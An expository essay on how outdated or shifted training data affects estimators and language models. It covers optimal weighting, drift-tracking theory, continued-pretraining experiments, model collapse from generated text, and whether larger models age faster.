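Plain pooling is as bad as using the old data alone, because an unlimited number of old examples outweighs the 100 target examples. At the best weight, adding the old data is equivalent to adding $1/b^2 = 25$ target examples, which is also what the old data are worth when used alone. The old data never do harm at this weight, but they help less as target data accumulate. They reduce the squared error by 20% with 100 target examples and by 0.25% with 10,000.

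Old data does harm when it is given too much weight. If the modeller adds old examples one at a time and gives each the same weight as a target example, the error first falls, reaching 0.0094 with 14 old examples, and then rises. With 33 it is back at 0.01, the error with no old data, and with more than 33 the estimate is worse than if the modeller had used none. Sequential offloading, which deletes the oldest batches, can stop this deterioration, but it can only give a batch full weight or none.

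In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) prove that the log loss lies between two bounds, neither of which falls as the share of training data from another distribution grows. They infer that adding such data makes the model worse. But their proof assumes unlimited training data and perfect training, so there is no sampling error, and the old data in the example above helped only by reducing sampling error.

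### Why good weights are hard to find

The best weight depends on $b$, which the modeller doesn't know but can estimate by the difference between $\bar x$ and the old mean. With 100 target examples this difference has a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate typically falls between 0.1, which gives a weight of 0.5, and 0.3, which gives a weight of 0.1. The resulting estimator has a mean squared error of about 0.0118, which is 18% worse than ignoring the old data.

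*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) sets up this problem in general terms and judges a combined estimator by the ratio of its mean squared error to that of the unbiased estimator alone. For the simple rule, the ratio is 1.18 when the bias is 0.2 and about 0.47 when the old data have no bias. So the rule reduces the error if the shift is small, which the modeller would have to know beforehand.

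Using held-out target data to choose the weight does not solve the problem either. The best weight improves the loss by only 0.001 nats per example over a weight of zero, while the difference between the two losses typically varies by about 0.04 nats from one example to the next. Reducing the standard error to the size of the improvement would take about 1,600 held-out examples. Training on those examples instead would give a much lower loss.

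With a single mean, any rule that beats the target average for some values of $b$ must do worse for others. Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s that this no longer holds for three or more means. If there are $d$ means, the James–Stein estimator moves the target averages towards the old means with the weight

$$w = \frac{(d-2)/n}{\|\bar x - \mu_t\|^2},$$

and its expected total squared error is lower than that of the target averages whatever the true means are. Take ten means, each off by 0.2 in the old data. The total error is 0.100 with target data alone and 0.080 with the best weight. The James–Stein estimator reaches about 0.086 without knowing the size of the shift. The ten differences together give a much more reliable estimate of the shift than one does, though the estimate of any individual mean can still get worse.

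In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) use this paradox to explain why adding "surrogate" data to a small target training sample can lower the test error even when the surrogate data are unrelated to the target. Surrogate data might come from other circumstances or from a generative model. Using the optimal weight was crucial to getting this benefit. They also found that a scaling law approximately describes the test error of models trained on such mixtures, and they propose using it to predict the optimal weight. This is more promising than estimating the shift from one small sample, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the fitted law describes the test error.

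### Tracking a mean that keeps moving

So far the target has stayed still. Suppose instead that the mean moves by $v = 0.01$ at every step, always in the same direction, and that each step yields one observation with variance 1. The modeller estimates the current mean by averaging the last $r$ observations. These are about $r/2$ steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind by about $vr/2$, and the expected squared error is approximately

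$$\frac{v^2r^2}{4} + \frac1r.$$

The error is lowest at $r = (2/v^2)^{1/3}$, which is about 27.

| Observations averaged | Error from drift | Sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.001 | 25 |

The best average uses only the last 27 observations, so an archive of a million would not lower the minimum error of 0.055. With $k$ observations per step, the minimum error is about $1.19\,(v/k)^{2/3}$, so collecting data eight times as fast cuts it to a quarter. This supports the earlier argument that the flow of data matters more than the stock when distributions change quickly.

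Computer scientists proved general versions of this trade-off in the 1990s. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, recount a line of work that ended with a 1998 result by Philip Long. It concerns classifiers with two possible outputs, and it limits the drift by requiring that consecutive distributions differ by at most $\Delta$ in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The complexity of the family of classifiers enters through its VC dimension $\nu$, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Training on the last $r$ examples gives a sampling error of order $\sqrt{\nu/r}$ and a drift error of order $r\Delta$. The two are equal when

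$$r = \left(\frac{\nu}{\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{which gives an error of order } (\nu\Delta)^{1/3}.$$

No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The moving mean has the same exponents, with its best window proportional to $v^{-2/3}$ and the square root of its error proportional to $v^{1/3}$.

These methods required an upper bound on the drift in advance, which is rarely available. In 2019, Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang posed the problem of doing without one, and Mazzetto and Upfal solved it. Their algorithm starts with the most recent example and keeps doubling the window. Each time, it compares the estimates from the last $r$ and the last $2r$ examples. If they differ by no more than sampling error could explain, it moves to the larger window. Otherwise it stops and uses the last $r$.

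In the moving-mean example, drift makes the averages over the last 16 and the last 32 observations differ by 0.08, but the sampling error of that difference is 0.18, so the drift can't be detected. For the last 64 and the last 128 observations, drift produces a difference of 0.32 with a sampling error of 0.09, which is easy to detect. The algorithm only has to detect when a longer window would start to increase the error. It doesn't estimate the speed of the drift, which would often be impossible from one observation per step.

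The error is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best bound any fixed window could give, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the window. This guarantee requires independent observations and a family of functions whose sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt r$. The proof inflates the sampling error by a factor of 21, so the result describes how the error scales but gives little idea of its size in a particular application. Text also violates the independence assumption, because websites copy one another.

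The result closest to language modelling is for distributions over $k$ possible outcomes. When the distribution drifts by $\Delta$ per observation, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives a total variation error of order $(k\Delta)^{1/3}$, using a window of order $(k/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ observations. Ignoring constants, 1,000 outcomes and a drift of one in a million per observation give a window of 100,000 observations and an error of 0.1. Earlier adaptive methods required $k$ as an input and could not handle new outcomes. Mazzetto's algorithm estimates the sampling error from the data, so it also works when the list of outcomes changes, as when an online shop adds products.

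Of these error bounds, only the lower bounds carry over directly to log loss. By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation error of 0.1 means a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats, so a limit on how well any method can track a drifting distribution is also a limit on its log loss. The upper bounds do not carry over because a model can have a small total variation error and still have infinite log loss, for example if it gives zero probability to a new word that appears once in 10,000 words.

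The worst case may be too pessimistic when drift follows a pattern. If the mean moves in a straight line, the modeller can fit a line to the history and use it to estimate the current mean. The squared error is then about $4/r$, or 0.004 after 1,000 steps, and it keeps falling as the history grows. Data of any age become useful again because the model now includes how the distribution changes.

Baby and colleagues develop this idea with wavelets, which break a sequence down into differences between neighbouring stretches of various lengths. Their method discards small differences as noise, rebuilds the sequence from the rest and takes its last value as the estimate. With the simplest wavelets, it matches the guarantee of Mazzetto and Upfal up to logarithmic factors. More elaborate wavelets can represent smooth trends with a few numbers. They gave lower errors than earlier methods in the researchers'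 experiments, but the theory does not guarantee an improvement for every type.

Some drift is unpredictable. If each step moves the mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best possible method is the Kalman filter, which reduces the weight of each observation by about 1% per step. Its squared error settles at about 0.01 however long the history is. No choice of weights can remove this error, because there are always too few observations of the most recent movements to estimate them accurately.

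### Updating language models

Continued training also weights the data by age. Take the simplest update rule for a mean, which moves the estimate $m$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new observation $x$:

$$m \leftarrow m + \eta\,(x - m).$$

An observation $k$ steps old then has a weight of $\eta(1-\eta)^k$. A constant $\eta$ makes the weight of old data decay exponentially, while $\eta = 1/t$ at step $t$ reproduces the plain average of the whole history. For the mean that moves by 0.01 per step, the best constant rate is about 0.07, and the squared error is again about 0.055. A neural network's learning rate has a similar role, though the network's weighting of old data has no such exact formula.

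In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested methods for updating language models on web text. They divided pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into 114 monthly sets from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on each later month in turn. In the longer runs, each of the 113 updates used about 2.9 billion tokens, bringing the total to 440 billion. They compared this with retraining from scratch roughly every two years on all the months available by then. The seven models trained that way used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many.

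Some updates used replay, which mixes pages from earlier months into the training data. In others, the peak learning rate fell from one month to the next. The table gives losses in nats per token relative to a single model trained on all 114 months.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, falling learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
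| Half new data, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

On earlier months, half replay with a falling learning rate came within about 0.001 nats of retraining, and on the current month it did better. Training only on new data gave the lowest loss on the current month but the most forgetting. Taking equal amounts from every month had the opposite effect, repeating the pooling problem on a much larger scale. By the end, less than 1% of each update came from the current month, and the loss on that month was 0.055 nats higher than with new data only.

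Forgetting is only a problem if the old distribution is part of the target. Someone who wanted to predict only this month's web pages would have done best without replay. The effect of replay also depends on the subject. Equal replay of all months raised the current loss on the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016, by 0.121 compared with training on new data only. It lowered the loss on the documentation of NumPy, a much older numerical library, by 0.032. Replay also helped on questions about mathematics and hurt on questions about programming from Stack Overflow. A single replay share cannot suit all of these, and Li and colleagues suggest adapting it in future work.

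The 2.6-fold saving in compute depends on how the methods were compared. The retrained models were up to two years out of date when tested, which raised their loss on current pages. The longer update runs also used 440 billion tokens in total, twice as many as the last retrained model. With 220 billion tokens, half replay with a falling learning rate had a loss of 0.025 on earlier months and 0.055 on the current month, both worse than retraining, so updating did not produce a better model from the same number of tokens. Updating takes less compute because each new version reuses the training of the previous one, whereas retraining starts again every time.

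None of the methods made much difference on later months, where losses ranged from 0.145 to 0.166. An update brings the model closer to the data in that update, but the model starts to fall behind again as soon as the updates stop. No method beat retraining on every evaluation. On 22 standard tasks, the final updated models averaged between 48.8% and 50.1%, compared with 50.6% for retraining.

More recent work starts with models that other organisations had already trained. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on educational web pages collected after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training data end. One data set contained 6 billion tokens from pages with high quality scores, and another contained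 40 billion tokens from pages that met a lower threshold. They then tested the models on questions generated from daily news, separating events before and after each model's cutoff.

Scores on events after the cutoff rose for five of the six models, by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on earlier events also rose for five of the six, by an average of 0.027. The average over thirteen general tasks stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. The smaller data set was about as useful as the larger one for two of the three models tested on both.

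The models also forgot many correct answers, which these averages don't show. The largest OLMo model corrected its answers to 26.0% of the true-or-false questions about earlier events but got wrong another 9.3% that it had previously answered correctly. Across 191 training configurations, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained. Higher learning rates increased both gains and losses, and at the highest rates the losses matched or exceeded the gains in most models.

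The next table gives the net change in the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | True/false, before cutoff | True/false, after cutoff | Multiple choice, before cutoff | Multiple choice, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | +16.7 | +12.2 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | +7.7 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | +7.7 | +4.8 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | +3.0 | +4.9 | −2.6 | +6.4 |
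| Llama 3.1, 8B | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −2.5 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

On true-or-false questions, the average gain was slightly larger for old events (5.4 points) than for new ones (4.6 points). This improvement may have little to do with new facts, since the models could have become better at handling such questions. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence of new knowledge, because the average gain was 0.5 points on old events and 4.1 on new ones.

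Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on old events mainly to the web data. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in these collections were new, and Common Crawl had visited the rest before. Training on recent web data therefore includes a fair amount of replay even if nobody adds any. They argue that studies of completely separate data streams therefore overstate forgetting. This is plausible, but the experiment did not include a version without the repeated pages.

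The size of the gains is also somewhat uncertain. Öncel and colleagues report results at the best learning rate for each model, which favours the updated version. When they retrained two of the models, scores on new events changed by 0.015 and −0.012, which is small compared with the largest gain of 0.09 but not compared with the average gain. Because these are scores on questions, they do not measure how many nats of the KL penalty the updates removed.

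### Training data written by models

Language models generate a growing share of the text on the web. This text follows the distribution of the model that generated it, so a model meant to predict human writing is training on the wrong distribution when it learns from it. Researchers call the resulting deterioration model collapse. They disagree about whether it can be avoided, partly because they study different rules for mixing human and generated text and define collapse differently.

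If a fixed share $p$ of the training data comes from a fixed generator whose mean is off by $b$, the pooled mean is off by $pb$, which gives a squared error of $p^2b^2$ however large the data set becomes. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) similarly finds that the excess error of linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent tends to a positive limit of order $p^2$ times the squared mismatch between real and generated data. The paper attributes this floor to mixing real and generated samples, not to the optimizer. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) had already proved for regression that the loss in performance generally persists unless the generated share shrinks to zero.

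Training data from other models may harm a language model less than a regression model. By the mixture bound in the previous section, a language model that can infer the source of a text loses at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$ nats per document on human writing. If 20% of the training documents come from other models, that is at most 0.22 nats per document, however poor those documents are. A linear regression cannot use context to identify the source, so it has to fit a compromise between the two sources. However, the bound applies only if the model family contains the mixture distribution and training finds it. The regression results show what can happen when these conditions aren't met.

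The prospects also change if the generator is the model itself and keeps learning. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a normal distribution fitted repeatedly to a growing pool of data. Each round adds a batch of real and generated samples, and the model cannot tell them apart. The generated samples are centred on the current estimate, so on average they leave it where it is. Only the real samples pull it towards the truth. If a share $s_t$ of the batch is real and the batch makes up a fraction $g_t$ of the enlarged pool, the average error $\delta_t$ of the estimated mean, starting from a given error, shrinks according to

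$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - s_tg_t)\,\delta_t.$$

Turgeman and Tirer prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when the sum of the products $s_tg_t$ is infinite. Any fixed share of real data satisfies this, even 1%. With batches of equal size, the real share can even fall to zero if it falls as slowly as $1/\ln t$, though $1/\sqrt t$ is too fast.

This differs from the regression results, in which any fixed share of generated data leaves a lasting error because the source stays equally wrong throughout. In the iterated model, the generator's error tends to zero if enough real data keep arriving, so its samples eventually become harmless. The error can grow at first, because each batch adds sampling error. When Turgeman and Tirer simulated batches that were 90% generated, the mean's squared error rose by 25% before it fell. The web contains both text already published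 by older models, which does not improve, and developers' newly generated data, which can.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. If more than half of each batch is generated, the squared error falls as the total number of samples to the power $-2s$, where $s$ is the share of each batch that is real. Halving it takes 32 times as much data when 10% of each batch is real and about $10^{15}$ times as much when 1% is real. With any practical amount of data, the 1% case is hard to distinguish from a permanent penalty.

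What happens if no new real data arrive? Under the same pooling rule, Turgeman and Tirer show that the mean's squared error never exceeds twice its initial value, but it does not return to zero. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a similar result for maximum likelihood in much more general families. They start with $n$ real examples and add $n$ generated ones in every round. For a normal mean, the batch in round $t$ makes up about $1/t$ of the pool, so its sampling error adds a variance of only $1/(t^2n)$. All the rounds together give at most

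$$\frac1n\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6n} \approx \frac{1.64}{n}.$$

Under these assumptions, the KL divergence from the true distribution stays of order $1/n$ with high probability, even as the share of real examples in the pool approaches zero. The original sample must be slightly larger when there are more rounds. The remaining loss is sampling error, which a larger real sample would have reduced.

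Barzilai and Shamir also construct families in which maximum likelihood works well on real data but fails after the first round of generated data. One family includes a narrow spike that can move to any position in a region where real data never occur. After the first fit, the model gives this region a small positive probability, so there is a fair chance that a generated sample will land there. If one does, the next fit places the spike on it, because that gives a very high likelihood. Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and attribute the failures to a lack of smoothness, since a small change in the parameters changes the distribution drastically. They believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the assumptions of their positive theorem, at least approximately. One assumption, an invertible Fisher information matrix, is doubtful because large networks generally lack it.

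*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reaches similar conclusions for tables of category probabilities. Without new information from the true distribution, the estimates only get worse from round to round. When the share of real data fell as $1/t$ and the batches grew as $t^2$ or $t^3$, keeping all earlier data did not restore convergence to the true distribution. Turgeman and Tirer's condition implies the same result, since the products $s_tg_t$ fall as $1/t^2$ and have a finite sum. With batches growing as $t^3$ and a rapidly falling share of real data, the final error could still be lower than the initial error, so the estimates can improve even if a penalty remains.

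The word "collapse" covers all of these outcomes. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) is often cited as evidence that accumulating data prevents it. In the paper's theoretical part, on linear models, collapse means test error that grows to infinity. This happens when each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, but the error stays below a fixed limit if the earlier data is kept. *Strong Model Collapse* uses the word for any excess error that does not disappear. Both results can be correct, because a bounded error can also be permanent.

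Experiments with language models have not settled how much of the loss caused by the wrong training distribution would remain with unlimited data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) compared models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters trained on up to 50% generated data. It concluded that modest shares are safe and suggests that the safe share rises with the logarithm of model size. But *Strong Model Collapse* finds that performance generally degrades more in larger models once the mismatch is significant. With finite training runs, researchers can find a share at which the damage is too small to notice, but they cannot show that the remaining loss would disappear with unlimited data.

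Weighting would help here as well if developers could tell which texts are generated. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that, with perfect detection, the real samples in a pool of a million, 90% to 95% of them generated, would be worth about a thousand times as many independent examples as the mixed pool. If less than half of each batch is generated, the advantage stays bounded however much data accumulates. In their experiments with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removing the generated images would have improved the final quality far more when 75% of the images were generated than when 25% were. Reliable detection is still an unsolved problem, so developers often have to choose weights without knowing which examples are generated.

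## Does the penalty grow with time, and do larger models reduce it?

The limit theorem covers any pair of distributions, so it doesn't determine how fast the penalty grows as training data age. If a mean moves steadily by $v$ per year, a normal model with variance 1 has a penalty of $(vt)^2/2$ after $t$ years, so doubling the age quadruples the penalty. If the mean instead takes a random step each year with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected penalty is $\sigma^2t/2$, so doubling the age doubles it. If new names replace old ones, the penalty levels off once most of the old names are gone. Finding out which of these patterns language follows requires measurements on dated text.

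### Why raw loss by month is misleading

As with the coin whose bias changed, a model's loss can rise simply because the new data are harder to predict. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2020 has a loss of 3.00 nats per word on text from 2021 and 3.10 on text from 2023. A model trained on 2021 text has a loss of 2.97 on that year's text, and one trained on 2023 text has a loss of 3.02 on its own year's. Of the 0.10-nat rise in the old model's loss, 0.05 comes from its disadvantage growing from 0.03 to 0.08 nats, and 0.05 comes from harder text. If text becomes easier to predict, an old model's loss can fall while its penalty grows.

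Web text does change in ways that affect its predictability. In three large web collections, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that documents became longer and easier to compress over the years. A fair test therefore needs a control model trained on text from the test period. Writing $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{control}}$ for the two models' losses on the same test text,

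$$L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{control}} = \big(L_{\text{old}} - H(P_0)\big) - \big(L_{\text{control}} - H(P_0)\big).$$

The entropy cancels, which leaves the difference between the two excess losses.

### An early controlled study

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) made this comparison on two collections of news articles and on abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. They tested on 24,000 documents per collection, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. The old model's training data ended in September 2017. They trained the control on the most recent documents up to the end of 2019, excluding the test documents, and made its training set exactly as large as the old model's. Both models were 287-million-parameter Transformer-XL networks, which keep a memory of earlier text.

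| Text | Perplexity, old model | Perplexity, control | Difference (nats per word) | Control's data from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.45 | 21.11 | 0.06 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 21.33 | 18.38 | 0.15 | 34.8% |
| arXiv abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 0.08 | 14.5% |

Each difference in nats is the logarithm of a perplexity ratio, for example $\ln(22.45/21.11) = 0.062$. It is the difference between two finite-data penalties, neither of which is known separately. The control also trained mostly on older text. With unlimited data this would hardly matter, because by the mixture bound a 6.3% share of current documents limits the control's penalty to $\ln(1/0.063) = 2.8$ nats per document, or 0.005 nats per word for an average WMT article of 551 words. But both models had limited data and size, so each has further errors that may not cancel. The differences measure how much outdated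 training data raised the loss of these particular models, and the KL divergence between the two periods could be larger or smaller.

Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the wider gap on CustomNews to rapid growth in the number of recent documents, which gave the control a far larger amount of current text. The wider gap therefore does not mean that the language in CustomNews changed faster.

The old model's disadvantage increased over the two test years in all three collections. The same pattern appeared for five earlier pairs of test years and for German news, where the disadvantage averaged 0.14 nats per word. In another experiment, the researchers kept the 2018–2019 test set and moved a training period of fixed size back in six-month steps, as far as September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the time between the training and test periods grew.

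### New names and changed usage

The old model's predictions deteriorated fastest for proper nouns and numbers. It did badly on the names of politicians who became prominent or changed roles, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo. Its predictions also deteriorated faster on articles about politics and sport than on those about lifestyle, which agrees with the Reddit experiment, where world news lost value much faster than history. Predictions of common nouns deteriorated more slowly, but common nouns are so frequent that they drove the overall trend.

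New or newly common words account for at most about half of the gap on WMT. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern", that occurred at least 50 times in the test set and were either absent from the training data or at least five times rarer there. The old model's perplexity on these words was 110, a loss of 4.7 nats each. They occurred 87,636 times, or about 0.7% of the test words if we estimate the total from the average article length, so they contributed about 0.03 nats per word to the old model's loss. A control that predicted every one of them with certainty would have gained only that much, and the full gap was 0.06 nats per word.

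At least half of the gap therefore comes from other words. Some of these could be rarer new names, since the count excludes anything that occurred fewer than 50 times. The rest must come from familiar words used in different proportions or contexts.

Direct questions make it easier to isolate missing facts. Lazaridou and colleagues wrote 438 questions about who held which government office in 2019, such as a country's president in a given month, and gave the models no text to consult. Accuracy fell substantially as the gap between the end of the training data and 2019 grew. *TiEBe* (2025) measured recall of notable world events in newer models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, and most models also refused to answer questions about these later events more often.

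A model's knowledge of individual events drops sharply at the training cutoff, and another year past the cutoff makes little difference. But the loss on ordinary text rises gradually, because later articles mention more and more events, people and products that the training data lacked.

Conditional shift may also contribute. According to *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), further training on unlabelled text from the target year is no substitute for labelled examples from the same period. A classifier can learn new names from unlabelled text and still assign labels by the previous year's conventions.

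### Released models before and after their cutoff

Most developers of large models do not train a control for every test year, so researchers often compare a released model's performance before and after its training cutoff. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this for 14 models and text from 2017 to 2023 in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*. They used each model's probabilities to compress the text and divided the compressed size by the original size. A rise of one percentage point in this rate is 0.08 bits, or about 0.055 nats, per byte of text.

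The table gives the change in the rate from 2017–2022 to 2023 for two families of models from Meta. Positive numbers mean worse compression. The original LLaMA models' training data ended in about 2020, and Llama 2's ended in September 2022.

| Model | Wikipedia | BBC news | Code | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.29 | −0.09 |
| LLaMA 13B | +0.57 | +0.46 | +0.33 | −0.08 |
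| LLaMA 65B | +1.10 | +0.75 | +0.45 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.22 | +0.36 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.36 | +0.41 | +0.17 | −0.11 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.62 | +0.71 | +0.27 | −0.06 |

Larger models appear to degrade faster after their training cutoff, but this may be because they can memorize more of their training text, which lowers their loss on documents from before the cutoff and makes the later rise look steeper. Li and colleagues note that a large gap between the two periods may indicate overfitting. Memorization is especially likely for Wikipedia, because they tracked the same 500 articles month by month. LLaMA 65B compressed the 2017–2022 versions to about 3.6% of their size, half the 7B model's rate. It compressed the 2023 versions to 4.7%, still far better than the 7B model's 7.8%.

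Llama 2 can serve as a rough control. Subtracting its change from that of the similarly sized LLaMA model removes changes in difficulty that affect both. On Wikipedia, the remainder rises with size, from 0.11 to 0.20 to 0.48 points. On news, it is 0.04, 0.05 and 0.04 points, so the apparent effect of size disappears. The control is rough because both families were out of date in 2023, and the earlier period includes two years in which only the older family was.

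General-purpose compression software can also help check whether the text itself became harder to compress, since it has no training data to go out of date. Gzip's rate on the 2023 news was about 2% worse, compared with about 5% for LLaMA 7B, so part of the rise on news probably reflects harder text. On code, gzip's rate improved by about 10% while every language model's got worse, so raw rates could understate how much the models had aged. The improvement on scientific papers is also ambiguous, because a model trained on papers from 2023 might have improved more.

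Cutoffs are also less sharp than this method assumes. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated knowledge and often found two points at which their performance changed. For Claude Sonnet 4, these were February 2023 and December 2024, while Anthropic lists a cutoff of January 2025 and the model's own answer was April 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a method that looks for the month whose versions of the same texts give a model its lowest relative perplexity. It also reports that OLMo 2 models' answers about 18 recurring facts do not consistently imply one current year. If the training data contains little about recent events, some of the decline starts before the official cutoff.

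Results from tests that score answers depend heavily on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight frontier models showed no decline over 26 months on questions that a language model had written from arXiv papers, but the same models declined after their cutoffs on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. Having a language model rephrase existing coding problems, without changing the solutions, also removed a decline that earlier work had reported. A score can therefore stay flat while the penalty in log loss grows.

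### How the penalty grows with elapsed time

The grid of models that Thomas and colleagues trained is the most complete recent measurement of loss against elapsed time. For each of three web collections, starting in 2013 and ending between 2022 and 2025, they trained a separate model on each year's text. Every model had 411 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$, its disadvantage is

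$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

So every test year has its own control of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. In all three collections, the disadvantage grew smoothly with the number of years between training and testing. It was also larger when models were tested on text newer than their training data than when they were tested on older text. This asymmetry is expected if later pages still mention old events, since earlier pages cannot mention new ones.

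Some of this drift comes from the way the text was collected. Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017. The number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Text written by language models also became more common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A model predicting a web collection faces these changes, but including them in the measured drift would overstate how fast human language changes.

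Other experiments roughly indicate the size of the disadvantage, though their reference models differ. In *TiC-LM*, the gap to a model trained on all months was about 0.15 nats per token on later months. In *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025), a model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity on later news than a model updated every month, a difference of 0.26 nats. The updated model had also trained on more text, so this figure combines the benefits of recent data and extra data.

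If language moved steadily in one direction, a modeller could extrapolate the recent changes in a model's parameters and get ahead of the drift. Madaan and colleagues tried this with a rule that adds a multiple of the latest change:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

They also averaged past versions of the parameters. No method consistently beat the latest version on their language, image and classification tasks, and the best value of $\alpha$ was sometimes negative, which means moving backwards. These results do not rule out a trend in the language itself, because many different parameter settings give the same predictions and a steady trend in the text need not move the parameters in a straight line.

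In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) studied a much longer time gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 and measured its loss per byte on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The loss rose for events after the cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

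The plateau is consistent with a bounded penalty from new names and topics. Once a description consists mostly of unfamiliar things, another twenty years adds little to it. But some later text had leaked into the training data, and the model knew about the New Deal and the founding of the United Nations. The published curve also doesn't control for differences in how predictable each decade's descriptions are, which could have affected its shape.

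The rate of ageing also depends on the domain. Thomas and colleagues compared training on the last five years of web text with training on everything up to the same date. The five-year window usually gave lower perplexity on the next year's web pages and biomedical abstracts, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. Lazaridou and colleagues did find a gap on arXiv abstracts, but their training set was far smaller and came only from arXiv. Old web text may teach a model enough about scientific writing that the text's age matters less on arXiv papers.

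### Whether larger models age more slowly

A larger model may have a smaller penalty because it can make better use of context to recognize a new situation. But it can also learn more facts that later become wrong, which would increase the penalty.

Suppose a text calls for the name of a prime minister. A small model has learned only that some politician's name should follow, and gives each of 100 names a probability of 1%. Its loss is 4.6 nats whether its training text is old or current. A large model gives 99% to the prime minister named in its training text and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other 99 names. Its loss is 0.01 nats if that text is current, but 9.2 nats if the text predates a change of government. Old data hurts the large model more here because it learned which name to expect, though it may still be much better on the rest of the text.

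Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a larger old model, with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than the original. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but its disadvantage against the control grew at a rate not significantly different from the smaller old model's. By the end of 2019, the smaller control outperformed the larger old model on both news collections. The test covered a narrow range of sizes and compared both old models with the same 287-million-parameter control. A larger control might have improved by more or less than the larger old model did, so the experiment does not establish whether size changes the gap between an old model and a control of equal size.

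In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters on versions of a web collection ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each model further on dated examples of five tasks and measured how much its score fell for each year between the original training data and the test data.

| Task | Loss per year, 20M parameters (points) | Loss per year, 1.5B parameters (points) |
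|---|---|---|
| Identifying a news article's publisher | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| News summaries | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| Political affiliation on Twitter | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Entities on Twitter | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Scientific papers | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The larger model lost about five times as much per year on average, although the smaller model lost more on political affiliation. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use subtle features of a period, which is the same mechanism as in the prime minister example. But these results are task scores after further training, which are hard to compare across tasks, let alone with a loss in nats. We also can't infer much about models with hundreds of billions of parameters from two sizes, one of them tiny by current standards.

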